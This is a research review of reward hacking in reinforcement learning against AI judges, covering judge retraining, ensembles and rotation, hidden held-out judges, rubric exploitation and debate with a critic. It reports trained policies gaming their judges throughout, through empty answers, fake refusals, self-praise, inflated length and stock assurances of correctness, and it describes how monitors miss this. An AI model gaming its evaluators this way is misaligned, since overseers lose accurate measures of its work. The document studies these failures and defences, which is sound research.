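*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported that a trained attacker could reliably beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs and far better than any human player, by exploiting its misjudgement of stones arranged in a ring. The attacker is otherwise a weak player, and amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack by hand.

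In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this weakness through nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against each attacker it had trained on, and it kept beating the earlier ones, probably because its training data still covered all previous rounds.

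The last attacker in the series still beat the final program in 42% of games when the program examined 65,536 positions per move, even though the attacker had used only 26% as much computing power in training. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker that had never faced the intermediate versions of the program. It used less than 5% of the program's training compute and won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move. Both attackers used variants of the original ring. To a human player, the variants look similar and are about equally easy to counter, but the program had not learned the general idea behind them.

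The repairs did make attacks harder. With the program examining 4,096 positions per move, the separate attacker won only 4% of games against the repaired version, whereas the original attacker had won 97% against the unrepaired one. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

A judge may be harder to defend than KataGo in one way and easier in others. Every game of Go has a definite winner, so KataGo always learned from correct labels, while a judge of essays may learn from wrong ones. But a Go attacker is trained only to beat KataGo and can use KataGo's network to plan its moves. A policy in training receives only the judge's scores, can also earn high scores with good work, and stops training after a fixed number of steps.

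The Go results show that fixing many examples of a weakness may not remove it, even under good conditions, but they don't show that an ordinary policy would find the exploits that remain. A developer may not need a perfect judge if those exploits are so rare that the policy is unlikely to learn them before training ends.

### Who supplies the labels

Retraining the judge requires correct labels for the policy's new outputs. Wolf and colleagues had a gold judge that could label any number of responses, but most developers would need people to do it. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators three minutes for each question. If each comparison took that long, 1,000 comparisons would take 50 hours. A company can collect that many labels for a few rounds of retraining, but not at every training step, so continuous methods rely on automatic labels.

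Labels can also be wrong on the outputs that exploit the judge. After the policy was trained, the people in Wen and colleagues' experiments accepted more of its wrong answers. If they had labelled data for a new judge, it would have learned to accept many of the same answers. A stronger model can make similar mistakes. The gold judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment gave high scores to fake refusals, so retraining a smaller judge on its labels would have reinforced the exploit.

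The cheapest option is to let the judge label its own data, but the arithmetic of the Bradley–Terry model shows why this can't correct an error. Let p be the probability that the judge gives to the first of two outputs being better, and let y be 1 if the label favours the first output and 0 otherwise. A training step then changes the difference between their scores in proportion to

y − p

Suppose the judge wrongly scores an exploit one point above an honest answer, so that p is 0.73. A correct label makes y = 0, and the change of −0.73 narrows the exploit's lead. If the judge supplies the label by picking the output it scores higher, then y = 1, and the change of +0.27 widens the lead. If the judge instead picks the exploit with probability 0.73, y averages 0.73, and the expected change is zero.

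REFORM avoids this problem, even though the judge guides the search, because it labels each response by which policy wrote it, regardless of the judge's score. A label can still be wrong, since a policy trained to write bad responses may occasionally write a good one. Pathmanathan and Huang had GPT-4 and Gemini check how often the responses were of the intended kind, and they suggest collecting human labels to improve the data.

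Wolf and colleagues mention an earlier method that repeatedly trained a judge on synthetic preference data. The judge improved on a standard benchmark, but its developers did not study overoptimisation. In mathematics, a judge might label its own data if it used a more careful procedure for labelling than for scoring. Zhou's judge, for example, accepted far fewer wrong answers when it first wrote its own solution. Verdicts from that slower procedure could be used to retrain a faster judge, at least on problems that the slower one can solve.

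## The view that several judges should vote or take turns

An output that exploits a flaw in one judge may fail with a judge that doesn't share it. Developers could therefore choose judges from different companies, or train them on different data, and have them vote or take turns. Exploiting a single judge's flaw would then not earn the full reward. Unlike retraining, this approach needs no new labels, but it works only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes.

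### Ways to combine judges

In a judge ensemble, every judge scores every output, and the reward can be the mean score or the lowest one. If the judges only accept or reject, using the lowest score means that every judge must accept an output, which is stricter than a majority vote. In judge rotation, only one judge scores each output. Developers can pick the judge at random, or use one judge for a whole stage of training before switching to another. They can also keep the same judge and rotate its prompt. An ensemble of three judges needs three times as many scores as a single judge, whereas rotation needs no extra scores.

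Developers need to put reward models on a common scale before combining them. Because Bradley–Terry training fixes only score differences, all of one judge's scores for a prompt could be ten points higher than another's. If developers used the lowest score, it would then always come from the same judge. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) solved this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a training term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Without a common scale, rotating judges at random would also give some outputs higher rewards just because a higher-scoring judge rated them. With GRPO, developers could avoid this by having the same judge score all the outputs in a group.

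### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose three judges accept a certain empty answer 90%, 10% and 10% of the time, and the policy writes it in about five (2%) of its 256 outputs per training step.

| Source of the reward | Empty answers accepted | Rewarded per step |
|---|---|---|
| First judge alone | 90% | 4.6 |
| Second or third judge alone | 10% | 0.5 |
| Random rotation | 37% | 1.9 |
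| Majority vote, independent errors | 17% | 0.9 |
| Unanimous vote, independent errors | 0.9% | 0.05 |
| Unanimous vote, fully overlapping errors | 10% | 0.5 |

Rotating the judges averages their errors, and so does taking the mean of their scores. With the mean, an empty answer that only one judge accepts earns a third of the reward, so the total exposure per step is again 1.9. According to the curve that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their single-judge runs, reducing the exposure from 4.6 to 1.9 would delay the start of exploitation from about step 58 to about step 145.

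Rotating judges can sometimes prevent the exploit, because a pattern spreads only if it passes more often than honest attempts do. If honest attempts pass half the time, an empty answer that passes 37% of the time becomes rarer. On hard problems, where perhaps 20% of honest attempts pass, the empty answer still spreads, but more slowly than without rotation.

Either of the stricter judges alone would have done better than rotation, but developers rarely know in advance which judge has which flaw. If each of the three judges had a different flaw of this kind, using any single judge would leave one flaw with an exposure of 4.6, while rotation would leave three flaws with an exposure of 1.9 each.

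Changing judges by stage gives the same average if the stages are short. But if the first judge is used for 100 steps, the policy may already be writing mostly empty answers when the second judge takes over. The second judge would reject most of them, but there might be few honest attempts left to reinforce. Some of Wolf and colleagues' policies had a similar problem when training continued from an earlier round whose outputs had become too uniform.

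A unanimous vote is much safer if the judges' errors are independent, but only as safe as the strictest judge if the errors overlap fully. Requiring unanimity also rejects more good work. If each of three judges independently accepts 90% of correct answers, all three accept only 73% of them, while a majority accepts 97%.

An ensemble or a rotation can also steer the policy towards flaws that the judges share. Suppose the policy writes a second kind of bad answer as often as the first, and each judge accepts it half the time. This shared flaw has an exposure of 2.6 with any single judge and also with rotation. The original flaw's exposure is higher than that with the first judge alone, at 4.6, but lower with rotation.

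### Errors that averaging can't cancel

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe this limit mathematically. If J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean score has the variance

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

so the ensemble is worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Four judges with unrelated errors count as four, and four with identical errors count as one. In a test with real judges, Afrin and Shihab found that an ensemble of four was worth only about 1.5. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers. With that correlation, the formula gives a limit of about 2.4 independent judges, however many the developer adds.

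Developers can't detect shared errors by looking for disagreement between the judges. If every judge gives one point too many for confident wording, the scores look the same as they would if confident answers were one point better. To tell the difference, developers need a measure of quality from outside the ensemble.

Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five judges. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and the judges' scores were used to pick one answer per problem. Using the best single judge's score gave a correct answer for 7.5% of the problems, compared with 10.0% for the judges' mean score and 10.8% for their minimum score. Always picking a correct answer when there was one would have reached about 37%. The differences between the rules were too small to be conclusive, but ensembles of five beat single judges by 2.8 percentage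 points when averaged over all possible judges (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The experiment involved no training, and only 3% of the model's answers were correct, so the results may not carry over to stronger models.

### The first training experiments

In 2023, Coste, Anwar and colleagues published *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the first study of whether ensembles reduce overoptimisation in language models. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold judge and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The five judges in each ensemble learned from the same data and differed only in the random starting values of their last layer and the order of the training examples. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the gold judge's labels to imitate disagreement between people.

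They compared the mean score, the lowest score and a third rule:

reward = mean − λ × variance

where λ sets the penalty for disagreement. Suppose the judges give a flawed response 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and all give an honest response 1.5. The mean favours the flawed response, 1.8 to 1.5. The lowest score favours the honest one, 1.5 to 1. So does the third rule with λ = 0.5, because the variance of 2.56 reduces the flawed response's reward to 0.52.

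In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the lowest score and the variance penalty prevented overoptimisation even with the reversed labels, where the mean did not. In reinforcement learning, the same two rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only with a small KL penalty. A single judge needed a penalty 20 times as large, which also made the policy considerably worse. Increasing the ensemble from three judges to four helped noticeably, but a fifth usually added little.

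With reversed labels, the variance of the judges' scores also grew during training, to about 2.5 times its original level when the reward was the mean score, but by only about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests that a policy trained on the mean moves towards outputs that some judges overrate. However, as in other experiments of this design, Coste and colleagues could not detect flaws that the judges had learned from the gold judge.

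Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five T5 models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave them 25 judges for each task and model size. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model.

On ordinary test data, all 25 judges were almost equally accurate. But when two judges from different starting models each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Judges with the same starting model were more likely to overrate each other's choices. In a summarisation task, responses picked by a single judge beat the untrained policy's responses 85.3% of the time on average. The rate was 87.3% with an ensemble whose judges shared a starting model and 90% with one whose judges didn't. In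 reinforcement learning, gold scores also fell least often with the more varied ensembles. Using an ensemble's lowest score generally worked no better than using the mean or the median.

Some exploits survived even in the most varied ensembles. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the human data to about 50%. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest sequence they copied from the source. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. All the judges in each ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty near their training examples, but that far from them all the members may make the same mistake.

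The measured amount of reward hacking also depended on the gold standard. It was lower when the evaluator had been trained on the same preference data as the judges than when the evaluator was PaLM 2, a general model that had not seen those data. This difference supports the concern about the gold judge in Coste and colleagues' experiment.

A later paper, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), reduces the computing an ensemble needs by putting several small scoring layers on top of one language model. It uses the lowest of their scores. But the judges then share most of their parameters, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that such judges are more likely to share errors. Wolf and colleagues also combined the judges from successive rounds of retraining, and some overoptimisation remained.

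### Ensembles of language models

More recent experiments use general-purpose language models as judges, often from several companies. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics. The reward was the log probability that a judge would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the current version of the policy judged its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. In longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, and the policy filled its solutions with empty assurances that the answer was correct.

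Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the logarithms from four judges: the current policy and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy again found stock ways of reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

This result is stronger evidence than a failure of the ordinary mean would be, because averaging logarithms gives a lot of weight to a judge that assigns a low probability. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the ordinary mean is 75%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to only 31%. An exploit that even one judge scored very low would therefore have earned much less reward.

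A vote can also repeat the judges' mistakes about good answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, policies trained against strict judges stopped answering questions about the capitals of former states. In the same paper, a majority vote of five equally strict judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct training answers about these capitals. The two policies then refused 85% and 95% of the questions of this kind that they could answer before. Four of the judges came from different laboratories, but when one of them rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually rejected it too (76% to 88% of the time).

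Even when no model is being trained against the judges, a vote among several may be barely more accurate than one strong judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best combination of three judges was correct 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

### Ignoring outputs on which judges disagree

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) had more success with a different rule. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical and scientific questions, with two language models scoring each response against a rubric. If the two scores differed by more than a set share of the scale, the response received the average reward of the rest of its group. This made its advantage zero, so training neither encouraged nor discouraged it.

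The researchers also tested a mean that gives more weight to the more confident judge. A judge that spreads its probability over several ratings gets a weight of 1 / (1 + the variance of those ratings). The table shows the trained policies' scores on a medical benchmark, where the untrained model scored 0.257.

| Reward | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
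| Each judge alone | 0.296, 0.338 | 0.338, 0.339 |
| Mean | 0.307 | – |
| Mean, ignoring disagreements | 0.347 | 0.295 |
| Weighted mean | – | 0.330 |
| Weighted mean, ignoring disagreements | – | 0.364 |

Taking the plain average of two judges' ratings worked worse than using the better judge alone. For the first pair, dropping the responses on which the judges disagreed improved the average, although this removed only about 5% of responses. For the second pair, the same method did worse than either judge alone unless the researchers also weighted the ratings.

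The results depended on the threshold. On a sample of 1,000 medical prompts, the first pair scored 0.314 without the rule and 0.330 when the researchers ignored differences above 30% of the scale. It scored 0.301 with a 25% threshold and 0.273 with a 35% threshold. This uneven pattern could partly reflect chance, and the researchers chose the 30% threshold using prompts from the same benchmark. GPT-4o-mini both trained and graded some of the policies, but the best method also ranked first when a model from another company graded the responses. On science questions, where the researchers repeated the training five times, the best ensemble scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

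The experiment tests whether ensembles produce better policies, not whether they prevent exploitation in long training. The rule should help against a flaw that only one judge accepts, because an output with that flaw no longer earns a positive advantage, but it does nothing about flaws that both judges accept. Liu and colleagues also warn that the rule can discard a response when only one judge has correctly noticed a safety problem in it.

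### Rotation is largely untested

No published experiment seems to compare a rotating judge with a fixed one during training. The closest evidence comes from ensembles that average their judges' scores, because random rotation gives an output the same reward on average as such an ensemble does. Rotation should therefore reduce the effect of flaws that only one judge has, but not the effect of flaws they share. It also makes the reward noisier, since the same output can pass with one judge and fail with the next, which may slow learning.

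Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, present AgentTune, a library for training AI agents. The library can pick the judge's prompt at random for each call so that the policy can't adapt to one fixed wording. They describe this prompt rotation as a defence against reward hacking but do not test its effect. They recommend using the judge mainly for evaluation, because calling it for every output would slow down training.

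Zhao and colleagues tested a 72-billion-parameter judge with and without the question in its prompt, and their results give a rough idea of what rotating prompts might achieve. On school arithmetic, a judge that alternated randomly between the two prompts would accept about 44% of empty answers. Using only the prompt without the question would be safer, because the judge then accepted none. On a general reasoning benchmark, the alternating judge would accept about 56%. Rotation would hardly help there, because the judge often accepts empty answers with either prompt.

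These estimates use fixed strings, whereas a policy could learn wording that works with both prompts. A proper trial would train the same policy against each judge or prompt alone, against a rotation, and against the mean and the minimum of their scores, then check the results against known answers. The runs would have to continue well past the point where exploitation begins with a single judge, because otherwise delayed exploitation would look the same as prevention.

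## The view that one judge must be kept out of training

With voting or rotation, every judge still contributes to the reward, so the policy can learn what they all score highly. A developer can instead keep one judge out of the reward and use it only to check samples of the policy's work. Training then puts no direct pressure on the policy to score well with this hidden judge. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the hidden judge's score stalls or falls, the training score has probably stopped measuring quality.

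*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, makes the case with an invented example. Suppose only 10% of the models a developer trains turn out aligned, meaning that they have the goals the developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a slight change to its parameters would let any misaligned model pass. If the developer trains models to pass the test, the misaligned ones will probably learn to pass, and a passing model still has only about a 10% chance of being aligned. If the developer saves the test for the end and discards every model that fails, the chance is 50%:

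odds that a passing model is aligned = (10 / 90) × (90% / 10%) = 1

Only 18% of models would pass, so the developer would have to train between five and six on average to get one.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply on the same site, uses the same formula to argue that holding a test back isn't always better. Training on the test weakens the second factor but may improve the first. For instance, if it raised the share of aligned models to 60%, a passing model would have a 60% chance of being aligned even if every model passed. The reply adds that developers can discard only a limited number of expensive runs. The runs also aren't independent, because the same people tend to come up with all the training methods, so each failure suggests the next attempt may fail too.

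### Secrecy is not enough

Hiding the judge's identity or instructions while still using its scores as the reward offers little protection, because training makes high-scoring outputs more likely even when the policy has no information about the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that saw only the user's question, not the rubric, and it still learned to exploit the judge.

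A strictly hidden judge neither rewards outputs nor filters them, because either use lets its verdicts influence training. Wong and colleagues found in their screening runs that a policy can learn to get past a judge that only decides which outputs to discard.

### Three hidden judges and a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues used such judges to study rubric training in medicine and science. In each field, they trained their main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept all other settings the same. The hidden panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same responses with the same rubrics as the training judges, so any difference in score came from the judges.

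Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited, meaning that it had rejected them at the previous check. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

| Field | Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
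| Medicine | Weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the rise in the rate is more informative than its starting level, because an unreliable judge changes some verdicts by chance and so will newly credit some unmet criteria even if the policy hasn't learned to exploit it. The rate can rise because false credits increase or because real improvements run out, and in both cases the reward becomes a worse guide to quality. When the researchers repeated the weak-judge training in medicine with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

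The two training judges made similar kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the 53,447 false credits, a judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the response never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or topic instead of the specific point. These proportions barely changed during training.

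Scores on HealthBench, an outside test, supported the panel's verdict. The test consists of medical conversations, and GPT-4.1 graded the responses against criteria written by physicians. The table shows the HealthBench scores for both medical policies and the panel's score for the policy trained with the weak judge.

| Step | Weak judge: panel score | Weak judge: HealthBench | Strong judge: HealthBench |
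|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports 25%, but its scores give 19%). The weak judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it, so a developer relying on that score would have had no reason to stop training.

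The panel's members do not fully agree with human experts. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field, using a measure on which 100 is perfect agreement. The panel's members scored 79 to 81, the strong judge 80 and the weak judge 75 to 76, so the strong judge was as close to the experts as the panel's members were. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of new credits, and some of those credits may therefore have been correct. The researchers also trained only once in each setting.

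### Warnings without a hidden judge

Querying three leading models about every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. They gave the policy the rubric and had it write ten responses to each question. Then they measured how likely the same policy was to write those responses with and without the rubric:

gap = average log probability per token without the rubric − average log probability per token with it

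The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of when that score peaked. With the weak judge, the gap stopped rising midway through training, about when the panel's score stopped improving.

The method works because the policy writes much better responses when it can see the criteria. The panel gave even the untrained model a score of 0.75 when it had the medical rubrics, about twice the highest score that the policy trained with the weak judge reached without them. But the gap only measures progress towards the rubric. If the rubric describes quality poorly, the gap will keep closing while the responses get worse.

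Training logs can also reveal hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* planted one known bias in each training run. The researchers recorded the score with and without the bonus for that bias, which let them date the start of hacking. A language-model agent then tried to find the same point from the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores alone. Its best version, which compared early and late responses, came within 16 steps of that point in five of six runs and was 82 steps late in the other. Simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The start of hacking would probably be harder to find with an ordinary judge, whose biases overlap.

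### When the hidden judges drop the rubric

The panel had used the training rubrics, so it couldn't show whether they described good answers. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had the same three models compare the untrained policy with the final medical policy trained with the strong judge. With the rubrics, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, they preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. They also rated each response from 1 to 7:

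| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight went to things a response should contain, such as a particular fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to avoiding errors and other faults. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the "contain" criteria to meeting 42.5%, but the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell slightly. Its responses became almost three times as long and made more false claims. The researchers did not test this explanation by changing the balance of the rubrics.

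The judges' instructions may have made the difference larger. The judges had to look especially for false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of response that the training produced. The overall rating fell by 0.24 points on HealthBench questions, compared with 1.02 on the original questions.

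A hidden judge therefore needs to look for different things from the training judge. Another model with the same rubric would have missed this problem. Even a judge with no rubric can miss a problem if it has the same bias as the training judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a policy rewarded for praising itself scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, while a policy trained without that bias scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole responses, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5.

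### Hidden answers instead of a hidden judge

When the correct answers are known, a simple program can replace the hidden judge. Zhou used one to audit models trained on their own verdicts about school mathematics. The program compared each final answer with the known one. Neither the policy nor the judge had access to the known answers, and the reward did not use them.

In the main experiment, a policy with 4 billion parameters had to answer in a fixed format that suppressed its step-by-step reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After training against the judge, the share of its answers to 1,319 test problems that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy did not widen. The inflated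 acceptance rate therefore came from using the judge as the reward, not from the training algorithm.

The judge can overstate accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong:

acceptance rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

In the main experiment, the limit was about 80 percentage points and the difference was 74. When the policy was free to reason, it solved 84% of the problems at the start, so the limit was 16 points. The difference was 9. Hidden checks are therefore most useful on tasks that the policy often gets wrong.

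Zhou also trained a Gemma model five times with the same method. In three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points without a significant change in accuracy. In the other two, the acceptance rate hardly changed or fell slightly. A developer who saw only the judge's scores would have chosen one of the three exploited models over the two sound ones.

Wang's comparison of policies and judges shows the same pattern. In all 11 policy-judge pairs where Wang recorded acceptance of held-out answers, the training judge accepted more of them by the end of training. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91%, even though the policy had become less accurate. Wang used 200 problems for this check and 5,473 for training, so a hidden check can need far fewer known answers than a training reward. But with 200 problems, chance can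 easily shift the measured accuracy by 3 points, so small declines would go unnoticed.

For code, developers can hold back some of the tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of cheating by programming agents, found this useful but "not foolproof". On clearly specified problems, no outright cheat passed all the hidden tests, although some programs that relied on shortcuts did. The tests also didn't cover every behaviour the problems required.

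### How a hidden judge wears out

A hidden judge that never gives rewards can still influence the final model. Developers save many versions of a policy, called checkpoints, and try different settings. If they keep whichever version the hidden judge scores highest, they select for the judge's errors as well as for quality.

Suppose a developer has 20 equally good checkpoints, and the hidden judge's scores for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of σ. The winner is the checkpoint with the luckiest error, and on average its score is too high by

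σ × (expected largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution) ≈ 1.87σ

If σ is 1.5 points, the winner looks about 2.8 points better than it is, even though all 20 candidates are equally good. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the multiplier on σ as 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16, so most of the overestimate comes from the first few comparisons.

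Selection is still worthwhile if the checkpoints differ in true quality. If that quality also has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the winner will score about 4 points above the average checkpoint, and half of that lead will be luck. Checkpoints from the same run also tend to share errors, which affect all their scores alike and don't change which one wins. Choosing among them may therefore inflate the winner's score less than the formula suggests.

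Hu and Tang measured this effect without any reinforcement learning. Language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, producing four new versions at a time, and the best version was kept if it beat the current one on a small set of questions. When the same 16 questions were reused throughout, the final score on them was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The questions had known answers, so the inflation came from selection, not from a judge's mistakes.

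The same bias arises on benchmarks whose questions are kept secret, as Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOTA or Luck?*, a study of public rankings of language models. They estimate that the two leaders' score of 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was about 0.9 percentage points too high. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many.

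The remedy is to measure the winner again on questions that weren't used to choose it. Hu and Tang found that 64 such questions were enough to remove the bias on average, but individual estimates of the improvement were still off by about 6 points. *EvoPolicyGym* (2026) is a benchmark in which AI agents improve programs through trial and error. It gives the agents feedback from one set of cases, uses 16 hidden cases to choose which version to keep, and calculates the final score on another 32 hidden cases.

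Retesting on fresh questions corrects for luck but not for a judge's consistent preferences. If the hidden judge overrates confident wording, it will favour the most confidently worded checkpoint on the fresh questions as well as the original ones. The final measurement then requires a different judge, questions with known answers, or human raters.

Developers overfit to a judge much more slowly when they use it only for selection than when they train against it. Choosing one of 20 checkpoints reveals at most about 4.3 bits (log₂ 20) of information about the judge's preferences. A training run can use tens of thousands of scores, and even a plain accept or reject can carry up to one bit. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* notes that developers can overfit to a test they use only for selection, but describes this as a much smaller problem in practice. The information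 still adds up if a team uses the same hidden judge for every choice of data, settings and checkpoint over many months.

### Detection and prevention

A developer can use a hidden judge to decide when to stop training, but it doesn't give the policy a better reward to learn from. The HealthBench scores in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment allow a rough comparison between stopping early and training with a better judge. Stopping the weak-judge run at its peak, at step 200, would have kept a score of 0.293 instead of 0.277, while training with the strong judge reached 0.319. In Zhou's main experiment, accuracy never rose, so there was no better checkpoint to go back to.

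A judge kept out of training can also fail to detect exploitation. When Zhou trained a policy against three judges at once, the share of the policy's wrong answers that a fourth, held-out judge accepted rose from 56% to 85%. Liu and colleagues' held-out gold judge accepted the fake refusals.

Preventing the problem means changing the reward, and the hidden judge can help show what to change. In the medical experiment, for example, the flaws it flagged, length and false claims, would have suggested that the rubric had too few penalties. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* recommends using good tests this way, on trial runs, to find which training methods to abandon. But if developers keep revising the rubric until the model scores well with the hidden judge, that judge has become part of training, and they need another one to check the final model.

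## The view that the judge needs an opponent or known answers

Rotating judges or keeping one hidden leaves each judge as easy to fool as before. Retraining can improve a judge, but only if someone correctly labels the policy's latest outputs. Developers can also add information, either by having an opponent point out an answer's faults to the judge or by using known answers for some of the outputs to correct the judge's mistakes.

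Kenton and colleagues argue for an opponent. They suspect that strong enough training will exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. They expect an opponent to hold up better than continual updates to the judge as models improve, because the policy itself plays the opponent. A more capable policy may be better at fooling the judge, but it should also be better at finding faults in its own solutions. This would matter most if exploitation worsens as the policy becomes more capable relative to the judge, though Wang's results cast doubt on whether it does.

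### How debate training works

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. In the version that Kenton and colleagues tested, one model plays both solver and critic. The solver writes a solution to a difficult mathematics problem, and the critic reads it and argues that it is wrong. A weaker, frozen judge reads both texts and decides whether the final answer is correct. The solver and critic can reason privately first, but the judge sees only what they write afterwards.

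The judge votes eight times. If r is the share of votes for the solver, the rewards are

solver's reward = r

critic's reward = 1 − r

If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1 (a constant-sum game), so each role can gain only at the other's expense. A wrong solution that fools the judge would earn the full reward if there were no critic, but here the critic can raise its own reward by learning to expose the error. Developers use the critic only during training and use the solver's first answer as the final output.

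### Results with and without a critic

When Kenton and colleagues trained the Gemini 2.5 Flash policy without a critic, it learned to imitate the judge's comments, and its accuracy fell. To track how well the judge told correct solutions from wrong ones, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones scores 0.69. If the policy learns to get 27 of the wrong ones accepted, the score drops to 0, because the judge then accepts 90% of both correct and wrong solutions.

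Without a critic, this coefficient fell steadily during training. With one, it stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for training on the known answers. The critic therefore closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The difference of two percentage points comes from four runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they note that this is overconfident, because it treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

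Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is the more useful result because developers would not have to stop training at exactly the right time. But debate took longer to reach that peak. Only half of each batch trained the solver, and the researchers had to quarter the learning rate to keep training stable. They don't know why accuracy levelled off below 77.3%.

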